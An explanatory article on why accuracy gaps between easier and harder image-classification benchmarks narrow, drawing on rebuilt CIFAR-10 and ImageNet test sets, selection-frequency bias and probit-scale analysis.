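# Why the gap between easier and harder vision benchmarks narrows, and what that says about progress in computer vision

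## What the gap is and how it is measured

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a picture. Researchers compare image classification programs, called models, on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled images with an agreed scoring method. Once models score close to full marks on a benchmark, someone usually builds a harder one, and the same models do much worse on it. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the easier benchmark minus its accuracy on the harder one, in percentage points. Newer models often close much of this gap within a few years.

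CIFAR-10, a 2009 collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, is a clear example. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to gather about 2,000 new images, now called CIFAR-10.1, and tested old and new models on both sets. One version of random features, a weaker method that predates the neural networks now dominant in the field, classified 85.6% of the original test images correctly and 73.1% of the new ones, a gap of 12.5 points. The best model of 2018 scored 98.4% and 95.5%, a gap of 2.9 points. Sampling error is too small to explain the change. The 95% confidence interval for the score on the new images is 71.1% to 75.1% for random features and 94.5% to 96.4% for the 2018 model.

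In the same results, the 2018 model beat random features by 12.8 points on the old images and by 22.4 points on the new ones. A narrowing gap shows only that newer models gained more on the harder set than on the easier one, and it doesn't explain why.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A model learns from a training set of correctly labeled images. It then labels a test set of images it should not have seen before, and researchers use the share it labels correctly to estimate how well it would do on other images of the same kind. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

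ImageNet is far larger. It became the standard benchmark for recognising objects through a yearly contest, described by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organisers released training photographs labelled in 1,000 categories and test photographs without labels, and entrants sent their predictions to a server for marking. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test vision systems, compares this format to a closed-book exam. The 2012 contest had 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, whose labels are public, so "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on those.

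Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's single best guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy, the contest's main measure, counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. When Recht and colleagues also rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the best ImageNet model they tested lost about 11 points of top-1 accuracy on the new photographs and about 6 points of top-5 accuracy. The more lenient measure nearly halved the gap for the same model and photographs. Below, "accuracy" means top-1 accuracy unless otherwise stated.

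A harder test set usually involves a distribution shift, a systematic difference between its images and those a model was trained or first tested on. For example, objects may appear from odd angles or in drawings instead of photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates natural shifts, which use unaltered images, from synthetic shifts, which researchers create by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images. All the harder sets listed below involve natural shifts.

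A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it is no longer useful for comparing models. The 2018 model scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, which left 1.6 points for later models to gain, and errors in the answer key can make the real margin smaller. A multimodal model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its benchmarks consist of questions about images instead of a labeling task with a fixed list of labels, but the accuracy gap between an easier and a harder set of questions is defined the same way.

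### The datasets

Seven image collections carry most of the evidence on classification.

- CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- ImageNet, in the contest version, has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from search engines.
- ImageNetV2 is the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues chose by following the original procedure.
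- ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, introduced, has 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet; paid workers took the pictures at home, with randomly assigned rotations, viewpoints and rooms.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a widely used neural network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
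- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects in 200 ImageNet classes; Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them precisely because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, found through image searches and cleaned by hand.

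Several of these sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so comparing them with the full ImageNet can badly misstate the gap. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, a gap of about 40 points. On ImageNet pictures from those 200 classes it gets 92.1%, because there are fewer classes and the builders of ImageNet-R avoided pairs that are easy to confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. With matching classes, the gap is therefore 56 points. Taori and colleagues always restrict the easier set to the classes of the harder one. Without this correction, the gap partly reflects which classes the builders picked.

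### The same model on both sets, or the best score on each

The CIFAR-10 figures come from running one model on both test sets. Another common way to measure the gap is to subtract one benchmark's frontier score, the best score any system had reached by a given date, from the other's. This is often easier because it requires only two leaderboards, but the two scores may come from different models.

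Suppose model A is the only one in the first year. The second year adds model B, tuned for the easier benchmark, and model C, trained with the harder one in mind. The scores in this example are invented.

| Year | Model | Easier set | Harder set | Same-model gap | Frontier gap that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | B | 92% | 70% | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | C | 85% | 80% | 5 | 12 |

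In the second year, the frontier gap fell from 20 points to 12, the difference between B's 92% on the easier benchmark and C's 80% on the harder one. No model in the table has a gap of 12 points. Someone who tracked the leader on the easier benchmark would report that the gap had grown to 22 points, while someone who tracked the leader on the harder one would report a fall to 5. The frontier gap always lies between the two leaders' gaps (or equals them, if one model leads on both), because neither leader can exceed the best score on the other's benchmark.

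A frontier gap describes what the field can do on each benchmark with its best available tool, while a same-model gap is better for judging whether a particular system copes with a change in the images. Barbu and colleagues measured same-model gaps for a series of top ImageNet performers from 2012 to 2018. Each lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, with no sign at that time of the gap closing. So the narrowing on CIFAR-10 did not occur on every harder set, even over the same years.

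A model with a smaller gap can still be less accurate. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They would still call the first model more robust because its accuracy drops less when the images change.

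Real training methods can also narrow the gap while making a model worse. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 with a 56-point gap on ImageNet-R again after adversarial training, in which a model trains on images with small pixel changes designed to fool it. Its gap fell to 43.5 points, but its accuracy dropped from 92.1% to 74.9% on the ImageNet pictures and from 36.1% to 31.4% on the renditions. Another version, trained on two kinds of heavily distorted images, had a similar gap of 45.2 points, but it kept 92.0% on ImageNet and rose to 46.8% on the renditions. Anyone given only the two gaps would rank the worse model slightly ahead, so a gap needs to be reported with both accuracies.

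### Harder for models and harder for people

A "harder" benchmark here is one on which models score lower, whether or not people find it harder. If people do equally well on both benchmarks, the harder one's pictures still contain enough information to answer correctly, so the gap reflects a weakness in the model. If people also do worse, because the pictures are blurred or the classes are ambiguous, some of the gap comes from the benchmark itself, and a model with human-level vision would show it too.

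ImageNet-A is at one extreme. Its creators estimate that people classify about 90% of the images correctly, while DenseNet-121, a standard network that was not used to choose them, gets about 2%. On ObjectNet, seven human annotators reached around 95% in a preliminary test. A ResNet-152, one of the strong models of 2016, got 29% on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues, who built ObjectNet, point out that its pictures are in some respects easier than ImageNet's, because the object is in the centre and little is in front of it. The images that people missed mostly showed unusual specimens or views from which the object is barely recognisable.

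The human evidence for the rebuilt sets is thinner but points the same way. Recht and colleagues took the roughly 5% of images that most models got wrong, 500 from the original CIFAR-10 test set and 115 from the new one, and showed them in random order to nine graduate students. The students averaged about 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. Five did better on the new images and four on the old. Recht and colleagues call this test preliminary, and with only 115 new images, each student's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The test also covers only the hardest images. The students got more than a fifth of these wrong, so people and models evidently struggle with some of the same images. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which people scored about equally well on the old and new photographs.

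Accuracy is also a coarse measure of how hard an image is for people, since they may need to look at one image longer than another even if they always get both right.

### Three readings of a narrowing gap

Newer models may have better general vision. If so, a model with a small gap has learned to recognise objects across backgrounds, angles and styles, not just in one test set. It should also stay accurate on harder test sets that nobody has built yet.

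Or the gains may be specific to the benchmark. Training data may have come to include the kind of picture that made the harder set hard. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this possibility about models pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Such training can help on ImageNet-R, but Instagram has many of the renditions that ImageNet excludes. The training data may also contain the test pictures or near copies of them, a problem known as contamination. To help detect this, ObjectNet has a one-pixel red border around every image, so that others can trace copies in training collections. And a set like ImageNet-A may be hard chiefly for models resembling the one used to select its images. In each case, the gap could close on one benchmark and stay wide on another.

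The third possibility is that the gap narrows because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The gap can never be larger than the distance from the harder test's score to 100%. Random features scored 73.1% on CIFAR-10.1, which allowed a gap of up to 26.9 points, while the 2018 model's 95.5% allowed at most 4.5. Two scores that both rise towards 100% have to converge, even if one test remains harder throughout. In the same results, the ratio of error rates grew as the gap shrank. Random features made errors 1.9 times as often on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10, and the 2018 model made them 2.8 times as often.

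## Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 gap that fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 comes from an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets to find out how much of the reported progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from overfitting. By 2018, researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost ten years, and they often chose a model's design and settings by its score on those images. A model chosen this way may have overfitted, meaning that it does well on those images partly through quirks that other images of the same kind don't share. Every model in the experiment did worse on the new test sets than on the originals, but the losses didn't follow the pattern that overfitting should produce.

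### Repeating the collection

CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact copy there, so Recht and colleagues could look up the search word behind each one. The words matter because they show what kinds of pictures make up each class. For example, the most common search word behind the "airplane" pictures was "stealth bomber". The team kept the 25 most common words in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One author took the role of the original student labellers, looked through the existing pictures for each word and picked about 9,000 more from the rest of Tiny Images. A second author removed any that were unclear or broke the original instructions. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining pictures, in the original proportions of search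 words, and removed near-copies of anything in CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, the team modeled the new test set on the original validation set, whose photographs come almost entirely from Flickr. They downloaded 208,145 candidates from Flickr, at first only from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. They sorted search results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included photographs from the original validation set, so the same workers judged both old and new pictures. For each class, the team sorted the old photographs into five bands of selection frequency and drew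 ten new ones in the same proportions across the bands.

Finally, the researchers looked at all 10,000 photographs themselves and replaced unsuitable ones over 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white shark photographs showed museum models or statues. The researchers did not test any vision model on either new test set until that set was complete.

### The drops and the trend lines

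The comparison covered 34 models on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original set | Rebuilt set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
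| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

On ImageNet the gap barely narrowed. It was 11.0 points for Fisher vectors, a method older than the neural networks, 12.5 for AlexNet, and 10.7 for PNASNet, the best model on the original set. Accuracy on the original set more than doubled between Fisher vectors and PNASNet. The Fisher vectors result is only a baseline, because the team's own version scored well below the published figures. The loss is large compared with the pace of progress at the time. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy of about 90% on the new photographs is close to the 89% that won the ImageNet contest in 2013, five years earlier.

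On both benchmarks a straight trend line describes the scores well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for CIFAR-10 are 1.63 to 1.76 for the slope and −78.6 to −67.5 for the constant. For ImageNet, they are 1.07 to 1.19 and −26.0 to −17.8. Subtracting each line's predicted accuracy from the original accuracy gives the gap. Each point gained on the original test set narrows it by about 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.11 on ImageNet, where a model has to gain about nine points to narrow the gap by one.

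The order of the models hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places, and the one that fell furthest, DARC, was in a part of the table where neighbouring models differ by a fraction of a point.

A straight line is still only an approximation. The ImageNet line predicts 18.8% accuracy for Fisher vectors on the new photographs, about five points below the measured result, and Recht and colleagues left that method out of their main plot. They got a much better fit on the probit scale, which applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to accuracies, giving a scale with no upper or lower limit. On that scale, one line fits all their ImageNet models, whose accuracies range from 21% to 83%, and they sketch a simple model of skill and difficulty that would produce such a line.

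*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 models on the new pictures and found a line with a slope of 1.62. The 2019 results add five models trained with AutoAugment, a method that learns which distortions of the training images help most. These five allow a small check on whether the 2018 line holds for models not used to fit it. The line predicts scores between 92.1% and 93.9% on the new pictures. The models scored between 92.9% and 95.5%, and each beat its prediction, by about half a point to 1.6 points. With 2,000 test images, only the largest of these differences is clearly more than chance.

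Some techniques also help more on the new images than the line predicts. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, raised one network's accuracy by 0.12 points on the old CIFAR-10 images and by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two scores into three parts, which add up to the whole drop:

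- The adaptivity gap is the model's accuracy on the original test set minus its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. It measures overfitting to the test set.
- The distribution gap is the model's accuracy on unlimited images of the original kind minus its accuracy on unlimited images of the new kind. It measures the effect of any systematic difference in how people gathered the two sets.
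- The generalization gap is the model's accuracy on unlimited images of the new kind minus its accuracy on the new test set. It comes only from the luck of the draw.

Random sampling error is too small to explain the 11 points that models lost on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, it moves a score by at most about 1 point either way at 95% confidence and 2 points at 99.99%.

Comparing many models from different years helps separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which is impossible with one model. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have overfitted more. Suppose half of each point gained on the old images came from fitting their quirks. Scores on new images of the same kind would rise only half as fast, giving the trend line a slope of 0.5. If all the progress were overfitting, the line would be flat. Recht and colleagues found slopes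 of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, with confidence intervals that exclude 1, and the models that came after the most tuning lost the least accuracy on the new images.

This is good evidence but not quite proof. Weak models have more room to improve on a harder test set, which can push the slope above 1 by itself. In principle, then, some overfitting could have reduced an even steeper slope to 1.69.

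In a second experiment, Recht and colleagues set aside some of the original training images, replaced them with the old test images, and retrained the models. A design tuned to the quirks of the old test images should do worse on the images set aside, but the models did about as well. Across five such splits, a VGG network scored 93.5% to 94.0%, against 93.6% on the usual CIFAR-10 test set and 84.9% on the new pictures. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet got about 92.6% top-5 accuracy on every split, against 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on the new photographs. The test is imperfect because researchers also tune models to learn the training images quickly and accurately, so those images aren't entirely neutral either.

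Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting in which reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount. Later models would still be better than earlier ones, and neither the ranking nor the slope would reveal the inflation. Testing for it would probably require images from the original collection that had been kept unused for years, and the team knew of none for either benchmark. They recommend that builders of future datasets set aside such images.

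Recht and colleagues also offer two explanations for why heavy reuse of the test sets did so little harm. The first is that a competition's test set can stay reliable through many entries if entrants learn only a little from each score, and the research community may work that way without having planned to. The second is that the models people train may be too alike for selection among them to exploit the quirks of a test set. The neural networks did share many of their errors on CIFAR-10, which fits the second explanation, but Recht and colleagues say their results do little to favour either one.

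### How much the choice of images matters

That leaves a distribution gap as the most likely explanation, even though the team had tried hard to avoid one. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the sets is hard to identify. A network trained to tell old pictures from new ones was right at best 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adding about 1,000 of the new pictures to the training set raised accuracy on the rest from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. Retuning a model's settings for the new pictures raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

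Near-copies explain a little more of the drop. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images closely resemble a training image, and most models classify nearly all of these correctly. Without them, a model that scores 93% would score about 92.4%, which explains 0.6 points of a drop of more than 8.

The new pictures don't seem to be harder for people. The graduate students did about as well on the hardest new ones as on the hardest old ones. Recht and colleagues also found that every new picture that all the models got wrong was recognisable and correctly labelled.

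The ImageNet results were clearer because the team could vary how they picked photographs. They built three test sets with hand-checked labels from the same Flickr candidates. The original validation photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| How they picked ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
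| Match the original's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Take any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Take those with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The first row is the set now called ImageNetV2. The same models lose almost 12 points of accuracy or gain 2 depending on how readily workers recognised the photographs. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the spread between the weakest and strongest neural networks the team tested, excluding AlexNet and a few others of similar accuracy. An accuracy gap between two datasets can therefore depend as much on a detail of how the images were selected as on several years of better models.

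The first row is also puzzling, because workers ticked the matched photographs slightly more often than the originals. The new photographs should have been about as easy, yet accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. With only ten or so workers per photograph, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate. ImageNet's builders had already filtered out poor photographs, whereas the new Flickr candidates still included many. A Flickr candidate ticked by eight of ten workers is therefore quite likely a weaker photograph that scored high by chance, while an ImageNet photograph with the same result is more likely a clear one that scored low by chance. Pairing the two makes the new set harder.

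The same paper uses a simplified model to show how large the effect can be. The model treats the rebuilt set as a mixture of photographs like ImageNet's and photographs like the unfiltered Flickr candidates. The share of the second kind is (α + β) / (n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per photograph and α and β set the shape of the distribution of selection frequencies on Flickr. In the paper's illustration, α and β both equal 2, so ten workers leave a share of 4/14, or 29%. Forty workers would reduce it to 9%, and no number of workers would reduce it to zero.

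The average of 0.73 didn't show the problem because it was calculated from the same readings used to choose the photographs, some of which were too high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgements from 40 workers per photograph. These workers picked the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. Both figures are higher than in the first study, partly because workers were screened more strictly. The screening should have affected both sets about equally, since workers couldn't tell which set a photograph came from. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

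If that estimate is right, about 8 of the 11.7 points arise because the new set is accidentally harder. On ImageNet, little of the gap could then come from the constant overfitting that Recht and colleagues couldn't exclude. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because two of the authors picked the pictures by hand and there were no selection frequencies to match.

### Thousands of models on the same line

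The trend lines so far come from published models tested on two rebuilt datasets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how general these trends are in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on held-out images from both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale. They used more than 3,000 models, from recent neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images.

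They report the quality of each fit as R², which would be 1 if every model lay exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |

CIFAR-10.2 is a second rebuild of CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, with different people choosing the pictures. The line fits its results closely, which shows that the fit doesn't depend on the taste of the two people who assembled CIFAR-10.1. The satellite task differs more from the original experiment, because models classify images from later years than those they trained on and are scored on their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. The line still fits almost as well. It doesn't fit every distribution shift,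 and one exception is tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data.

Miller and colleagues also separately varied the models' size and settings, the number of passes through the training data, and the amount of training data, using random subsets as small as 1% of CIFAR-10. Each change moved models up or down the line but kept them close to it, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. A half-trained network therefore loses about as much accuracy on the new images as an older design that matches its accuracy on the old ones. On CIFAR-10 the gap narrows as accuracy rises, whatever the source of the improvement, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that newer designs handle unfamiliar images better.

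These results also make overfitting to the test set a less likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 drop. Nobody spent years tuning nearest neighbours, or a network stopped halfway through training, to the CIFAR-10 test images. If such tuning had inflated the published scores, these models should lose less accuracy on the new test set than published models with the same original score, but both groups fall on the same line.

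Miller and colleagues also tested models trained only on ImageNet, which includes the kinds of object in CIFAR-10, on the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures. Nothing in that training favours the old pictures over the new ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet models still did worse on the new pictures. So part of the usual gap seems to come from learning the peculiarities of CIFAR-10's training images, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods in general.

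Miller and colleagues conjecture that for models trained only on the standard training set, accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet determines accuracy on the rebuilt version to within 1 point. Older theory gave only an upper limit on the gap between a model's two accuracies, based on how much the two sets of images differed, and did not predict the actual gap.

Later work also supports the finding that model rankings are stable. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet. The ranking also holds on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. But accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to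 another, even when the datasets are similar.

According to the essay, the original experiment is hard to repeat with current models because many now train on huge collections gathered from the web, and outsiders often can't tell what those contain. Recht and colleagues knew exactly which images their models had trained on and could search them for near-copies of the new test images. ImageNetV2's photographs come from Flickr and have been public for more than a decade, so a model's web data may include some of them.

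## How a scale that ends at 100% narrows the gap

The CIFAR-10 gap fell from 12.5 points to 2.9, and part of that fall must come from the percentage scale itself. Working out how much requires a measure of the distance between two test sets that doesn't shrink just because scores are high. The probit scale is one candidate, and the theory of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues sketched explains what it measures.

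### Skill and difficulty

The theory gives each vision model a skill s and each image a difficulty τ. The chance that the model labels the image correctly is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A model whose skill equals the image's difficulty is right half the time. If its skill is one unit above the difficulty, it is right 84% of the time, and if two units above, 98%.

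The accuracy on a whole test set follows in four steps:

1. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a random draw Z from the standard bell curve is below s − τ. That is the same as the probability that Z + τ is below s.
2. Suppose the difficulties in the test set also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all images, so it equals the probability that Z + τ is below s when the image, too, is a random draw.
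3. The sum of two independent normal quantities is normal, and their means and variances add up. Z + τ therefore has mean μ and variance σ² + 1.
4. Accuracy is then Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives the score on the probit scale, (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which rises linearly with skill.

Now take an easier test set with mean difficulty μ₁ and variance σ₁², and a harder one with μ₂ and σ₂². The same model has the same skill on both, so s drops out of the two equations and leaves a line:

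probit score on the harder set = u × probit score on the easier set + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The offset v shows how much harder the second set is on average, relative to the spread of its difficulties. It equals the probit score that a model with exactly 50% on the easier set gets on the harder one. The slope u compares the spread of difficulties in the two sets. If the spreads are equal, u is 1 and every model has the same probit gap, −v. If the harder set has the wider spread, u is below 1 and the probit gap grows with skill, because the same gain in skill raises the probit score less on that set.

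Recht and colleagues stress that this is not the true explanation of their results. They picked the normal curve because it makes the algebra easy, and other S-shaped curves would also give a linear relationship.

### A constant lag, seen in percentages

If the two sets are equally varied and the score on the harder one is always one probit unit lower, the normal curve determines the score on one set from the score on the other. The last two columns were calculated from unrounded accuracies.

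| Probit scores | Easier set | Harder set | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 | 50% | 16% | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 2.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 84% | 50% | 34 | 3.2 |
| 2 and 1 | 98% | 84% | 14 | 7.0 |
| 3 and 2 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 | 16.9 |

The harder set is as far behind in skill in the last row as in the first, but the gap in points widens, peaks where the two scores are equally far from 50%, and then closes almost completely. The newer models in this example have only become better at images in general, but someone who started measuring when the scores were 84% and 50% would see the gap fall from 34 points to 2, and might conclude that the models had learned to handle the harder images.

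### The published scores on the probit scale

The same conversion works on real results. The probit gaps and error ratios below are arithmetic from the accuracies that Recht and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Model | Original and rebuilt scores | Gap in points | Probit gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% and 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
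| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% and 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% and 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% and 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% and 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% and 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% and 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
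| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% and 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest model in the table (random features) and the strongest (PyramidNet) have the same probit gap. PyramidNet scored 98.4% on the old pictures. Applying the random-features probit gap to that score predicts 95.5% on the new pictures, which is what PyramidNet scored. A constant probit gap can therefore account for the whole fall in the percentage-point gap, from 12.5 to 2.9.

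The data can't show that the lag was exactly constant. With only about 2,000 new pictures, the confidence interval for PyramidNet's new score corresponds to a probit gap between 0.35 and 0.55. Across the 30 models in the 2018 version of the experiment, the gap ranges from 0.40 to 0.57 with no clear trend. DARC, the model that fell furthest in the ranking, has the largest gap, so the measure does pick up real differences between models.

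On ImageNet, the probit gap grew slightly, while the gap in percentage points ended about where it began. The gap in points rose and then fell, as in the invented example, because the scores run from well below 50% to well above it.

The ceiling at 100% also helps explain why the trend lines have different slopes, 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. With a constant probit gap of 0.45, a model near 93.5% on the old CIFAR-10 pictures gains about 1.8 points on the new ones for each point on the old. With a constant gap of 0.34, a model near 78% on the old ImageNet pictures gains about 1.2. Much of the difference in slope comes from how close the models are to 100%, so it is weak evidence that CIFAR-10 models were learning to cope with new images faster.

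A stricter check for overfitting is whether later models have larger probit gaps, because a constant lag is enough to push the slope above 1. On CIFAR-10, later models don't have clearly larger gaps. On ImageNet, the gap rises from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet. That rise could reflect a little overfitting, but it could equally mean that the new photographs vary more in difficulty.

### Points, error ratios and probit units

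The gap in points is the number of extra mistakes per hundred images, which is probably what matters most to someone about to use the model. The ratio of error rates shows how far the easier test understates the rate of failure. PyramidNet makes only 2.9 more mistakes per hundred on the new CIFAR-10 pictures than on the old ones, but its error rate almost triples. Recht and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the two measures diverge. Error rates grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler networks and about 3 for some of the more accurate ones, even though the more accurate networks had a smaller gap in points.

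The probit gap estimates how much less skilled a model is on the harder set, but only if skill and difficulty work roughly as the theory assumes. The logit scale is similar but uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Miller and colleagues use the probit but report that either scale makes their trend lines much straighter, since a quantity that stops at 0% and 100% can follow a straight line only over a limited range. However, the two scales give different results for CIFAR-10. The logit gap, calculated similarly, is 0.78 for random features and 1.06 for PyramidNet.

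Between those two models, the gap fell by about three quarters in points, stayed level in probit units and grew by about a third in logit units, while the ratio of error rates grew by half. The narrowing therefore depends on measuring the gap in points. Each measure implies a different standard for "no change", and the scores alone are not enough to determine which standard is right.

### Other ways to get a line

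The 2018 paper explains the line without any bell curves. It supposes that both test sets mix the same easy and hard images in different proportions. A model gets a share a of the easy images right, and its error rate on the hard ones is κ times as high. If easy and hard images make up shares p₁ and p₂ of the old set, and q₁ and q₂ of the new one, then:

old error rate = (p₁ + κp₂) × (1 − a)

new error rate = (q₁ + κq₂) × (1 − a)

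Both error rates are proportional to 1 − a, so the new accuracy is a linear function of the old one. Suppose κ is 6 and hard images make up 10% of the old set and 40% of the new. A model that gets 10% of the easy images wrong has an error rate of 15% on the old set and 30% on the new, a gap of 15 points. A better model that gets 2% of the easy images wrong has error rates of 3% and 6%, a gap of 3 points. The gap narrows here too, although the images and their relative difficulty stay the same.

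In its simplest form, the mixture doesn't quite fit the data. Dividing one error rate by the other cancels a, so the ratio should be the same for every model, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 1.9 to 2.8. Recht and colleagues present the mixture only as an illustration, and real test sets surely contain more than two kinds of image.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from how similar the models are. Better models mostly get right the images that weaker ones do, plus some others. For every pair they compared among 66 of the ImageNet models, the images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong made up less than 9% of all images. For 76% of pairs, they made up less than 5%.

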